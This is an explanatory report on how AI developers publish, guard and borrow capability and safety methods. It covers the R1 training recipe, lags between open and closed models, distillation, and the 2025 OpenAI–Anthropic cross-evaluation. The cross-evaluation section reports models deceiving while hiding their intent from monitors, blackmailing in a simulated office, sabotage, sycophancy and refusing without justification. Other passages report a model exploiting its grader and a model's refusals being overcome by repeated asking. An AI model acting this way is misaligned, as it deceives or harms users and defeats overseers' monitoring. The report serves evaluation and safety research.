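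DeepMind's recent hiring difficulties fit the idea that publication helps recruitment, but do not prove it. The data company Zeki tracked major AI developers' hires of researchers and advanced engineers. DeepMind's share of those hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. In mid-2023 it hired about 12 such people worldwide for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with tighter publication rules.

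Much else changed over those years. Three current and two former employees told Nolan about cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. OpenAI's record also fits poorly with blaming secrecy for departures. It withheld the methods behind GPT-4 in 2023, yet in 2025 it hired 5.7 people for each one who left.

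Strict publication rules may do more harm at a company whose staff joined for the research than at OpenAI, where people who join today know what to expect. One former DeepMind engineer said that people who arrived before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and were suddenly asked to build products.

### Reputation, checking and influence

Reputation can also make companies more willing to share. Several of Sandhaus and colleagues' interviewees were more open to giving data to academics than to competitors, because this would improve their company's reputation without directly helping a rival. Companies might therefore share data privately with universities even if they refuse to publish it openly. Sandhaus and colleagues urge academics to reject any agreement that does not let them publish adequate data, since otherwise the company improves its reputation while the public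 learns little.

Publication also lets outsiders check a company's work, but the interviews contain little evidence that companies publish for this reason. Almost all of the 25 researchers in the study by Field and colleagues favoured greater transparency as a way to reduce the risks of automated AI research. This was what the researchers wanted companies to do, and their employers may see outside checking mainly as a source of embarrassment.

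A company may also publish to influence its competitors and the government. OpenAI, for example, published a warning about models that hide their intentions in the reasoning they write before answering. Researchers from several organisations soon issued a joint warning on the same subject, a wider response than a private memo could have drawn.

But a company that publishes to influence policy will choose subjects that serve that aim. If the former OpenAI policy researcher is right that work on problems without solutions rarely gets published, lawmakers will read mostly about problems the company says it can solve.

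### What researchers think of publication rules

Surveys can include people whom journalists would have no reason to interview. The largest relevant survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, had 524 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences. A strong majority thought that research institutions should review papers for potential harm before publication. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it was conducted before ChatGPT existed.

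Those respondents supported reviewing whether a paper might hurt people. The scientists who spoke to the Financial Times said DeepMind also reviewed whether a paper might help a competitor, which the respondents did not necessarily endorse. The respondents had only moderate trust in most Western technology companies to develop AI in the public interest, and more in scientific organisations, so many might have wanted someone other than the company to carry out the review. The sample included only people who had published, so it would have missed researchers whose employers never let them publish.

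*The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) describes strong concern about secrecy at a June 2026 meeting in San Francisco, where researchers and company executives worried that talent, computing power and data were accumulating inside a few closed companies. But the organiser, Andy Konwinski of the Laude Institute, opened the day by calling open AI research critical to democracy, and an event with that purpose will mostly attract people who already favour openness.

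A more informative survey would ask a random sample of researchers at each leading developer whether they wanted to publish the last project they finished, whether the company let them, and what reason it gave. Because everyone would describe their latest project, the results would depend much less on who had a grievance. The companies would have to let their staff answer, and a company that had blocked many papers would have the most reason to refuse.

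## How fast capability methods reach competitors

A six-month embargo like the one reported at DeepMind protects a company's lead only until competitors work out the method themselves. Google published the transformer architecture in June 2017, and OpenAI released GPT, a model built on it, a year later. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it withheld the method it had used to train the model to reason. DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, about four months later.

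### The transformer

In June 2017, eight researchers working at Google published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind nearly every current language model. Older models read a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward, which tended to lose early details. A transformer uses a calculation called attention to compare the words with each other directly, so it can link "it" to "ball" in "the dog chased the ball until it burst". It can make many of these comparisons at once, which suits modern chips, so engineers could train much larger models.

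OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, and the T stands for transformer. Björkegren notes that OpenAI made the code and weights freely available. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google did not offer the public a rival chatbot until 2023.

The transformer is a weaker case against publishing than it may appear. The paper clearly helped OpenAI, but Google had known the design for longer than anyone, and for five years it could have built the same product. Google might not have been able to keep the design secret for long anyway, since academics in Montreal had published an early form of attention in 2014. Publication also does not necessarily help small competitors catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the transformer saves proportionally more computing power in larger training runs, so the companies with the most chips gain the most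 from it.

### The recipe for R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and that o1 did better with more training and more time to reason. It did not disclose the algorithm or the data. It also hid the full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

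DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, along with a paper on the model's six-step training recipe. A longer, peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in *Nature* that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

1. DeepSeek began with a base model, V3-Base, which it had trained on web pages and e-books.
2. The base model attempted problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic that a computer could check. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Nobody showed the model how to reason. The result, R1-Zero, could solve hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and mixed Chinese with English.
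3. DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Its staff and another of its models rewrote them in a clearer style, and DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the results.
4. This model went through more reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
5. The improved model wrote several solutions to each of many problems. DeepSeek kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on the whole set.
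6. A last round of reinforcement learning added general requests. Two further models graded the answers, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

The reinforcement learning compares the model's attempts at the same problem with each other. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that problem. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and four are right. Each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the training makes the steps behind the right answers more likely. If only one attempt is right, it scores 3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the rewards do not differ and the model learns nothing from the problem. The older method, which OpenAI had published in 2017, needs a second model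 of about the same size to estimate how well an attempt is going. DeepSeek's method saves that expense.

The paper also describes what failed, which can save a competitor months of work. DeepSeek had tried to grade each step of the reasoning separately, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the grader.

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and R1-Zero and the code for running them, but not the code for training them. It published a sample of the training data and described the rest, so a competitor had to collect its own problems and produce its own 800,000 examples. The stated cost of $294,000 covers the main training runs and producing DeepSeek's examples. It excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model and the cost of the base model, which was about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI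 Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the 2024 papers of a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and the December version of OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2. On difficult science questions, o1 scored 75.7 per cent and R1 scored 71.5. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from China.

DeepSeek's R1 achieved results similar to o1's four months after OpenAI previewed o1. OpenAI has never published its method, so R1 does not show that DeepSeek had discovered the same one. DeepSeek was already working on part of the problem when it published its scoring technique in February 2024, seven months before the preview.

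### Measuring the lag

Later estimates of how far competitors trail the leaders mostly compare closed models with open-weight ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the simplest method, which counts the time between the date a closed model first reached a given score and the release of an open-weight model that scored no higher. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an index that combines several tests, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But when GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model scored 60, and nobody yet knew when an open model would match it.

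Epoch AI repeats such a comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its own index of general ability. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. To test this, it redraws the test scores at random many times, repeating some and leaving out others, and recalculates the index each time. Epoch AI counts the open model as having caught up with the older closed model if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the redraws.

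The average lag was four months under a lenient rule, and six months when the open model's score had to be strictly higher.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. The network result is weaker evidence because AISI has fewer tests of that kind. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months for a newer version, GLM-5.3.

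| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 10 months |
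| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI found a narrower gap than in 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose slightly. Some gaps were also longer than the averages. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on its programming test.

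The true gap is probably larger than four months. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily for public tests, and *How far behind are open models* finds that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI also warns that it can only score models with enough public test results, and the leading developers sometimes withhold their best models. However, people often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly and make the gap look larger than it is.

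### What a lag can't show

Suppose Alder's new model sets a record with error replay, and Birch matches the score four months later. The measured lag is four months however Birch did it. An engineer may have taken the details from Alder to Birch, or Birch's staff may have read Alder's announcement and guessed the rest. They may also have been working on the same idea for a year already, used a different method, or bought more chips.

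A method can also spread much faster than the scores suggest. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. This is unconfirmed, and Anthropic did not release a reasoning model until February 2025. Even a company that understands a rival's method on the first day may need three months for a new training run. Measuring from the announcement can also understate the lag, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

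A competitor that knows every method may still trail because it has too few chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Chinese models therefore lag behind American ones partly because of a hardware shortage, which publishing more research would not fix.

The lag figures are also weak evidence about secrecy among the leading American developers. Between 5 February and 8 April 2026, four of them released models whose scores on Epoch AI's index differed by well within the margin of error: OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6) and Meta's Muse Spark (155.1). All four companies withhold their most valuable methods, so either the methods spread anyway or each company found something equally good.

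### Papers and hints

The spread of a method is easiest to trace when it has been published in a paper. Huan Sun of Ohio State University, quoted in Scientific American, thought that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025, up to September, might have drawn on DeepSeek's R1 in some way. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, said that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the method suggested that it worked. Methods also spread from small developers to large ones. DeepSeek's rivals can read its papers and have more chips to use the methods on.

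An announcement may be enough for a good team to reproduce most of a method's performance. DeepMind announced the success of its protein model AlphaFold 2 in late 2020 but did not publish the details until 15 July 2021. Epoch AI recounts that a small group of academics, who knew only the general design, published their own version, RoseTTAFold, on the same day as DeepMind's paper. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, so after seven months of secrecy DeepMind had kept a lead of only about ten points.

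Putting most of a company's AI chips into reinforcement learning for reasoning was a large risk until OpenAI released o1, which made the risk much smaller even though OpenAI had not published its training method.

### Employees and lawsuits

An engineer who changes jobs takes unpublished knowledge along, such as which settings failed and which results not to trust. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has voided nearly all non-compete clauses since 1872. An engineer there can leave one developer and immediately join a rival, though confidentiality agreements still apply.

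All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, several to found AI companies. One, Łukasz Kaiser, went to OpenAI and worked on its reasoning models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. These people certainly took knowledge with them, but nobody outside the companies can say which methods each person brought, or whether the new employer would soon have found them anyway.

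Researchers who change jobs probably spread methods more among American companies than from American companies to Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also estimates that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

A company can sue if a departing employee takes documents. In the best-known case, over self-driving cars, Google's sister company Waymo accused Uber in 2017 of using secrets from about 14,000 files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded before he left. Uber settled during the trial in February 2018 by giving Waymo shares then worth about $245 million, so the jury never decided whether Uber had used the secrets. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing one file and was sentenced to 18 months in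 prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served it.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that OpenAI had hired xAI's engineers to obtain xAI's secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint because it did not describe wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to revise it. Hiring someone who has taken files does not prove that the new employer asked for them or used them.

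Trade-secret law gives general ideas little protection. A company may lawfully invent the same method independently or work it out from a rival's public product. Lawsuits are also slow. The Waymo case took a year to settle, long enough for several generations of language models to be released and replaced. The threat of a suit may still deter people from copying files, but a count of lawsuits would not show that effect.

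### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation, or training on a rival's answers, could make Birch's model better at mathematics, but Birch's engineers would learn nothing about error replay.

DeepSeek's own experiments suggest how well this works. The company trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model by reinforcement learning and another on R1's 800,000 examples. The first copy scored 47 per cent on the school mathematics competition and the second 72.6 per cent, not far below R1. But DeepSeek could train on R1's full reasoning, whereas a company copying o1 would have seen only the answers and summaries OpenAI chose to show.

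Soon after R1 appeared, OpenAI and Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had used large amounts of output from OpenAI's models. In a memo to Congress in February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. Anthropic made similar accusations that month against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* (2026) reports that the American developers now exchange information about suspected distillation but have not shown how much Chinese progress depends on it.

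During the *Nature* review, DeepSeek replied to the accusation about R1 by saying that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It admitted that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers from those models, but said it had not deliberately included them in the final phase of pretraining. Sun found the reply as convincing as any reply in a publication could be, though DeepSeek has not released the data that would settle the matter.

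DeepSeek also tested its recipe on a small language model for mathematics released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's preview of o1. Reinforcement learning raised the score in the mathematics competition to 22.3 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent for the ordinary version of the same model. This is good evidence that the method works without copying from o1, but it does not rule out that copying helped R1, which scored far higher.

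MiniMax may have gained more. Anthropic says MiniMax had at least ten million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that these could contain 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), about 25 times as much text as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. The estimate depends on Anthropic's count and a guess about the length of each exchange. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could make up for part of a tenfold shortage of computing power, but probably not all of it.

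A developer can slow distillation by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding the model's reasoning, or selling its best model only to chosen customers. Limiting who can buy the model would work best but would also cost the most in lost sales.

### The dispute over open weights in 2026

By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for customers, were both warning American policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers can't withdraw access, improve the safeguards or stop misuse after releasing a model's weights. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which rules presented as protecting the public actually protect the largest companies.

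The two companies had something to gain, because open-weight models undercut their prices. For example, one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.2 did not get as far.

But independent testers support Amodei's main point. AISI, which sells no models, also describes the risk of an open release as irreversible. The safeguards on the open models it tested did little to stop it. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, AISI could usually get it to comply by asking again a few times. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

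The urgency of the danger depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and UK AISI reached a similar verdict on Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July 2026 but had not yet published its weights. If open models trail by four to seven months, network defenders have about that long to prepare, provided they can use the closed models in the meantime.

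OpenAI, which has released open-weight models, denied that it opposed openness. A spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for national rules, which the company did not specify. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, feared that researchers would lose access to Chinese models, which they can study and modify more freely than closed ones.

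The dispute mixes two complaints that call for different remedies. One is that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, which would be the same problem if Moonshot had kept its weights secret. The other is that anyone can remove a model's safeguards, which applies whether the developer copied from a rival or invented everything itself. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could in practice restrict models that owed nothing to American ones. An outsider would have trouble telling which models were distilled from American ones, since most developers, open or closed, do not publish their training data.

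## Which safety methods and tools competitors have adopted from each other

Developers rarely say where a capability method came from, but they are more willing to name the source of a safety method. They do this in research papers and in system cards, the safety reports that many of them release with new models. These documents show some of what rivals have adopted from each other.

Suppose Alder publishes a test that counts how many real addresses a model reveals. Birch might ignore it, try it once, or run it before every release. Routine use benefits Birch's customers most but is the hardest to observe, because Birch can run the test every week without telling anyone. The public record therefore probably understates adoption. But citations can exaggerate it, since citing a rival's paper takes much less effort than using its method.

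### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has spread further than any other safety method. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published it in 2017. OpenAI then applied it to language models, including InstructGPT, which it described in early 2022. Anthropic published its own version that April, and DeepMind used the method for Sparrow, a research chatbot, in September.

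Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic had simply picked up a competitor's idea. DeepMind had helped to invent the method, and Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, two of the 2017 paper's six authors, took their knowledge of it with them when they later left OpenAI and helped to found Anthropic.

Meta is a clearer case of borrowing, because it took both a method and data from its competitors for its main product, the open-weight model Llama 2. According to its July 2023 paper on the model, Meta trained reward models, which predict what people would prefer, on more than a million comparisons it had collected. It added comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had released publicly. The reward model for safety learned partly from about 44,000 of Anthropic's comparisons of more and less harmful answers.

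Navaie found no independent verification in ten alignment papers, four of which were about human feedback. But a paper can't cite checks done after it was published, and several companies have since made RLHF work on their own models. Their results are good evidence that RLHF makes models more helpful and better at following instructions, but poor evidence that it prevents rare disasters, because companies would keep using it for its commercial value even if it didn't.

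OpenAI published the essentials of RLHF before ChatGPT showed how much money the method could make. Commercial value gives developers a reason to keep a method secret, so they might not publish a similarly valuable one today.

### Training on written principles

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and they don't show what standard each person applied. In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which replaces human judgments about harm with those of a model guided by a written list of principles.

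In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, as human choices do in RLHF. People still supply the comparisons about helpfulness.

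Google's December 2023 report on Gemini describes part of the safety training as loosely inspired by Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Google used its own content policies as the principles and had a model revise answers and choose between them.

DeepSeek also named Constitutional AI in its December 2024 report on V3, the base for R1. It used V3's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions, which have no answer that a computer can check, and reported much better results in subjective evaluations. Anthropic had developed the method to reduce harm, but it also improved V3's capabilities. DeepSeek seems to have wanted better answers at least as much as safer ones.

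OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, appeared the same month. OpenAI shows a reasoning model the safety rules that apply to a request and collects its reasoning and answers. A second model, which also has the rules, grades them. OpenAI then trains on the best examples with the rules removed from the request, so the model has to learn the rules. It follows this with reinforcement learning, again using a grader that has the rules. If a user asks how to forge a parking permit, the finished model should recall the rule about forgery and work out whether it applies.

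OpenAI's paper contrasts its method with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, in which a model does not have to learn the text of the principles because they only decide which answers the training rewards. Both methods use written rules and an AI grader, but OpenAI may not have got either from Anthropic. Its GPT-4 report of March 2023 already describes models that graded answers against a written rubric during safety training. DeepMind's Sparrow had 23 written rules, which human raters applied, three months before Anthropic's paper.

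OpenAI therefore seems more likely to have developed its approach in parallel than to have borrowed it, though it was still working on GPT-4's safety training when Anthropic's paper came out. The documents don't show what its staff had read. Google and DeepSeek, by contrast, both acknowledged borrowing.

### The joint evaluation of 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. They published separate reports on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. Anthropic's report is *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025).

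| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor's models | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Main subjects | Conflicting instructions, tricks to get round safeguards, invented facts, scheming | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, secret sabotage |
| Examples of scale | 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each; 13 scheming scenarios, each run 100 times | About 1,250 long automated conversations; 50 open-ended investigations of each model |

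Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison. Both relaxed some filters outside the model that would have blocked the tests, so the results describe the models themselves. ChatGPT or the Claude app might have stopped some of the harmful answers.

The models differed most on OpenAI's tests of factual knowledge, which they took without web search. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more often, so they gave more correct answers and more invented ones. On one test, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

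The scheming scenarios tempted a model to deceive someone, for example by claiming to have finished an impossible programming task. The two companies' models had almost the same results, although OpenAI had designed nearly all the scenarios to catch its own smaller reasoning models. OpenAI's staff noticed that o3 usually wrote in its reasoning that it planned to lie. Opus 4 tended to avoid such language even when it then deceived someone, which would make it harder to monitor.

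Anthropic found o3 at least as well behaved as its own models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, including some about drugs and bombs, and a simple direct request was often enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In a simulated office where a model could blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9 per cent of trials and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Anthropic had to alter the scenario for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with those for others.

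OpenAI's report, on its own, suggests that Claude refused too much. In Anthropic's tests, o3 refused without justification in about 4 per cent of extreme scenarios, compared with under 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Both results can be right, because OpenAI asked about obscure facts and Anthropic set tasks such as routine security work. This is a good argument for cross-testing, since a company that writes all its own tests may never ask the questions its models handle badly.

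Automatic grading was a weakness in both companies' tests. OpenAI's grader sometimes counted a polite redirection as a failure to refuse, more often with Claude than with other models. Staff who read the conversations concluded that grading errors explained most of Claude's apparent deficit on one test. Anthropic used Claude to grade conversations, mostly without telling it which model it was grading. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models from their own company, so this may have favoured Claude. Anthropic's favourable result for o3 is more convincing because it goes against that bias.

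Anthropic admitted that it had put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Its software passed tool commands as plain text, in a format built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 per cent of all conversations. The software also did not preserve a model's hidden reasoning between turns. This may be why the Claude models did much better at secret sabotage, which requires a model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without being noticed. Anthropic left out o3-pro because its software did not work with that model.

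Neither company claimed its comparison was exact. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, but the exchange also gave each company a chance to object to unwelcome findings. All the models had already been released, so the findings could not have delayed a release.

The exercise is much better evidence that competitors can try each other's tests than that they adopt them. OpenAI welcomed Anthropic's unusual scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, but did not commit to running them. Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because it requires expertise in unfamiliar models and a lot of organising. They thought releasing test materials for anyone to use would scale better.

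Relations between the companies were also poor. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that August over an allegation that OpenAI's programmers had broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude to help build new models.

### A second round that may never have happened

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* described talks on a new agreement. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), each company would get access to the other's commercial models through the usual programming interface, and neither would keep data from the tests. Rai treated the talks as continuing, but two days later *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan,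 2026) reported that the companies had dropped the deal at the contract stage. The outcome is uncertain because the accounts conflict and Ehsan wrote for an investment site. As far as is publicly known, the companies have not repeated the 2025 exercise.

OpenAI said it was working on safety problems with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

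OpenAI gives more access to testers that do not compete with it. In November it announced agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the work, they can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and can talk to the engineers. OpenAI would be unlikely to show training data to a competitor such as Anthropic. An evaluator that works for several developers could pass on what it learns from one to another, but the contracts that give it this access may also prevent that.

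### Inspect and Petri

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models, in 2024. A tester supplies the questions or tasks and a way of marking the results, and Inspect handles the rest, including the connection to each company's models.

METR said in January 2026 that it had switched to the Inspect testing framework to measure how long a task AI systems can complete. The best public evidence that a leading developer uses Inspect is Anthropic's auditing tool, Petri. The Decoder reports that Petri is built on Inspect, and anyone can confirm this in Petri's code. OpenAI has published its own testing software, and public code cannot show which framework a company uses most internally.

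Petri automates the kind of conversation that Anthropic used in the joint evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Petri*, a researcher describes a situation to investigate, and an AI agent then plays the users and imitates the tools in a long conversation with the model under test. The software scores and summarises what the model did. A researcher can try out an idea in minutes instead of building a test by hand.

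Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 after using earlier auditing agents in the system cards for its Claude models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025) reports that Anthropic ran it on 14 leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and found problems in all of them. According to Anthropic, the UK institute used a pre-release version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since announced that it is donating Petri to a new home. It has also added software called Dish, which makes the tests more realistic so that a model is less likely to notice it is being tested.

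None of these users is a competitor testing its own models. Anthropic ran Petri on GPT-5, but that does not make OpenAI a user of the tool. Rivals may well use it internally, but announcing this would invite questions about what they had found.

In 2023, Anthropic researchers published a sycophancy test in which a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. Its competitor xAI has reported results from this test in the model cards for more than one version of Grok. The test is easy to copy, needs no agent to play the user, and produces a single percentage.

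### Tools for looking inside a model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal calculations represent. A single unit in a neural network often responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this activity as a sum of patterns:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that describes the model's activity at one point, each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern, and $f_i$ is how strongly that pattern is present. Training makes nearly all the $f_i$ zero for any piece of text. Researchers can then look at the text that activates one pattern and often find a common theme, such as flattery or errors in code.

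Anthropic published an influential paper on sparse autoencoders in October 2023, shortly after a group of mostly independent researchers had published similar work. In May 2024 Anthropic applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI applied it to GPT-4 within weeks, but limited the number of active patterns differently, by keeping a fixed number of the strongest and setting the rest to zero. That summer Google DeepMind released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, which outsiders could use without paying to train their own.

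The three companies exchanged sparse autoencoders faster than any other safety technique, and they did so entirely in public. Anthropic has used patterns found by sparse autoencoders to examine a new Claude model before release. The other two companies clearly tried the technique, but their papers don't establish that it became part of their routine safety checks. In March 2025 a DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and gave them lower priority. That was a sensible reason to hold back, and publishing the result gave other developers a chance to avoid the same disappointment.

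### Why the connection protocol spread faster

In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets AI systems use outside services, such as a calendar or a company's database. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and the head of Google DeepMind announced support in April. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to a new foundation that OpenAI helped found within the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Adoption is easy to confirm because the companies advertise it and customers can connect their own services.

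Suppose there are 5 AI assistants and 100 services. Connecting every assistant to every service takes $5 \times 100 = 500$ pieces of software without a common format, but only 105 connectors with a format like MCP, because each assistant and each service needs just one. When OpenAI adopted MCP, it could use every connector that people had already written for Claude. Anthropic also benefited, because programmers had more reason to write connectors that would work with ChatGPT as well.

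A safety tool offers a competitor much less. If Birch adopts Petri, it gets a list of faults that it then has to pay to correct. Most of the benefit goes to the public, and customers don't choose a chatbot based on the software its testers use.

MCP was also easier to adopt. It specifies the form of messages and works with any model, whereas an auditing tool may need to be adjusted for each one. OpenAI's models, for example, had trouble with Anthropic's format. Test results may also embarrass a developer, which isn't a risk in supporting MCP.

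Part of the difference in speed may only be apparent, however, because outsiders can see at once that a product supports MCP but may never learn that its maker runs Petri. Petri also came out almost a year after MCP.

The wide use of MCP created the shared weakness that critics of common standards worry about. In July 2025, security researchers reported that a flaw in an MCP add-on with more than 400,000 downloads could let a malicious service run commands on a user's computer. The flaw was in the add-on, not the protocol, so the add-on's developer could fix it with an update.

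### When a competitor buys the tool

A foundation now controls MCP, but other common tools belong to companies, and a competitor can buy them. On 18 May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was acquiring Stainless, a start-up founded in 2022. Stainless generates the code libraries that programmers need to use an online service, working from a technical description of the service. It had produced all of Anthropic's official libraries, and hundreds of companies relied on it for libraries or MCP connectors. Its users included OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main rivals (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Just Bought a Developer Tool Used by OpenAI, Google*).

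Stainless does not train models, so the purchase gave Anthropic no direct view of its rivals' methods. But a company that relies on a competitor's software has to consider whether the competitor will raise the price, neglect the features it needs or stop the service. It may also have to give the competitor a description of a new product before launch. Even if none of this happens, a cautious rival may pay to replace the tool. Rivals would have the same worry about a safety tool owned by one developer, which is a practical reason for Anthropic to give Petri away.

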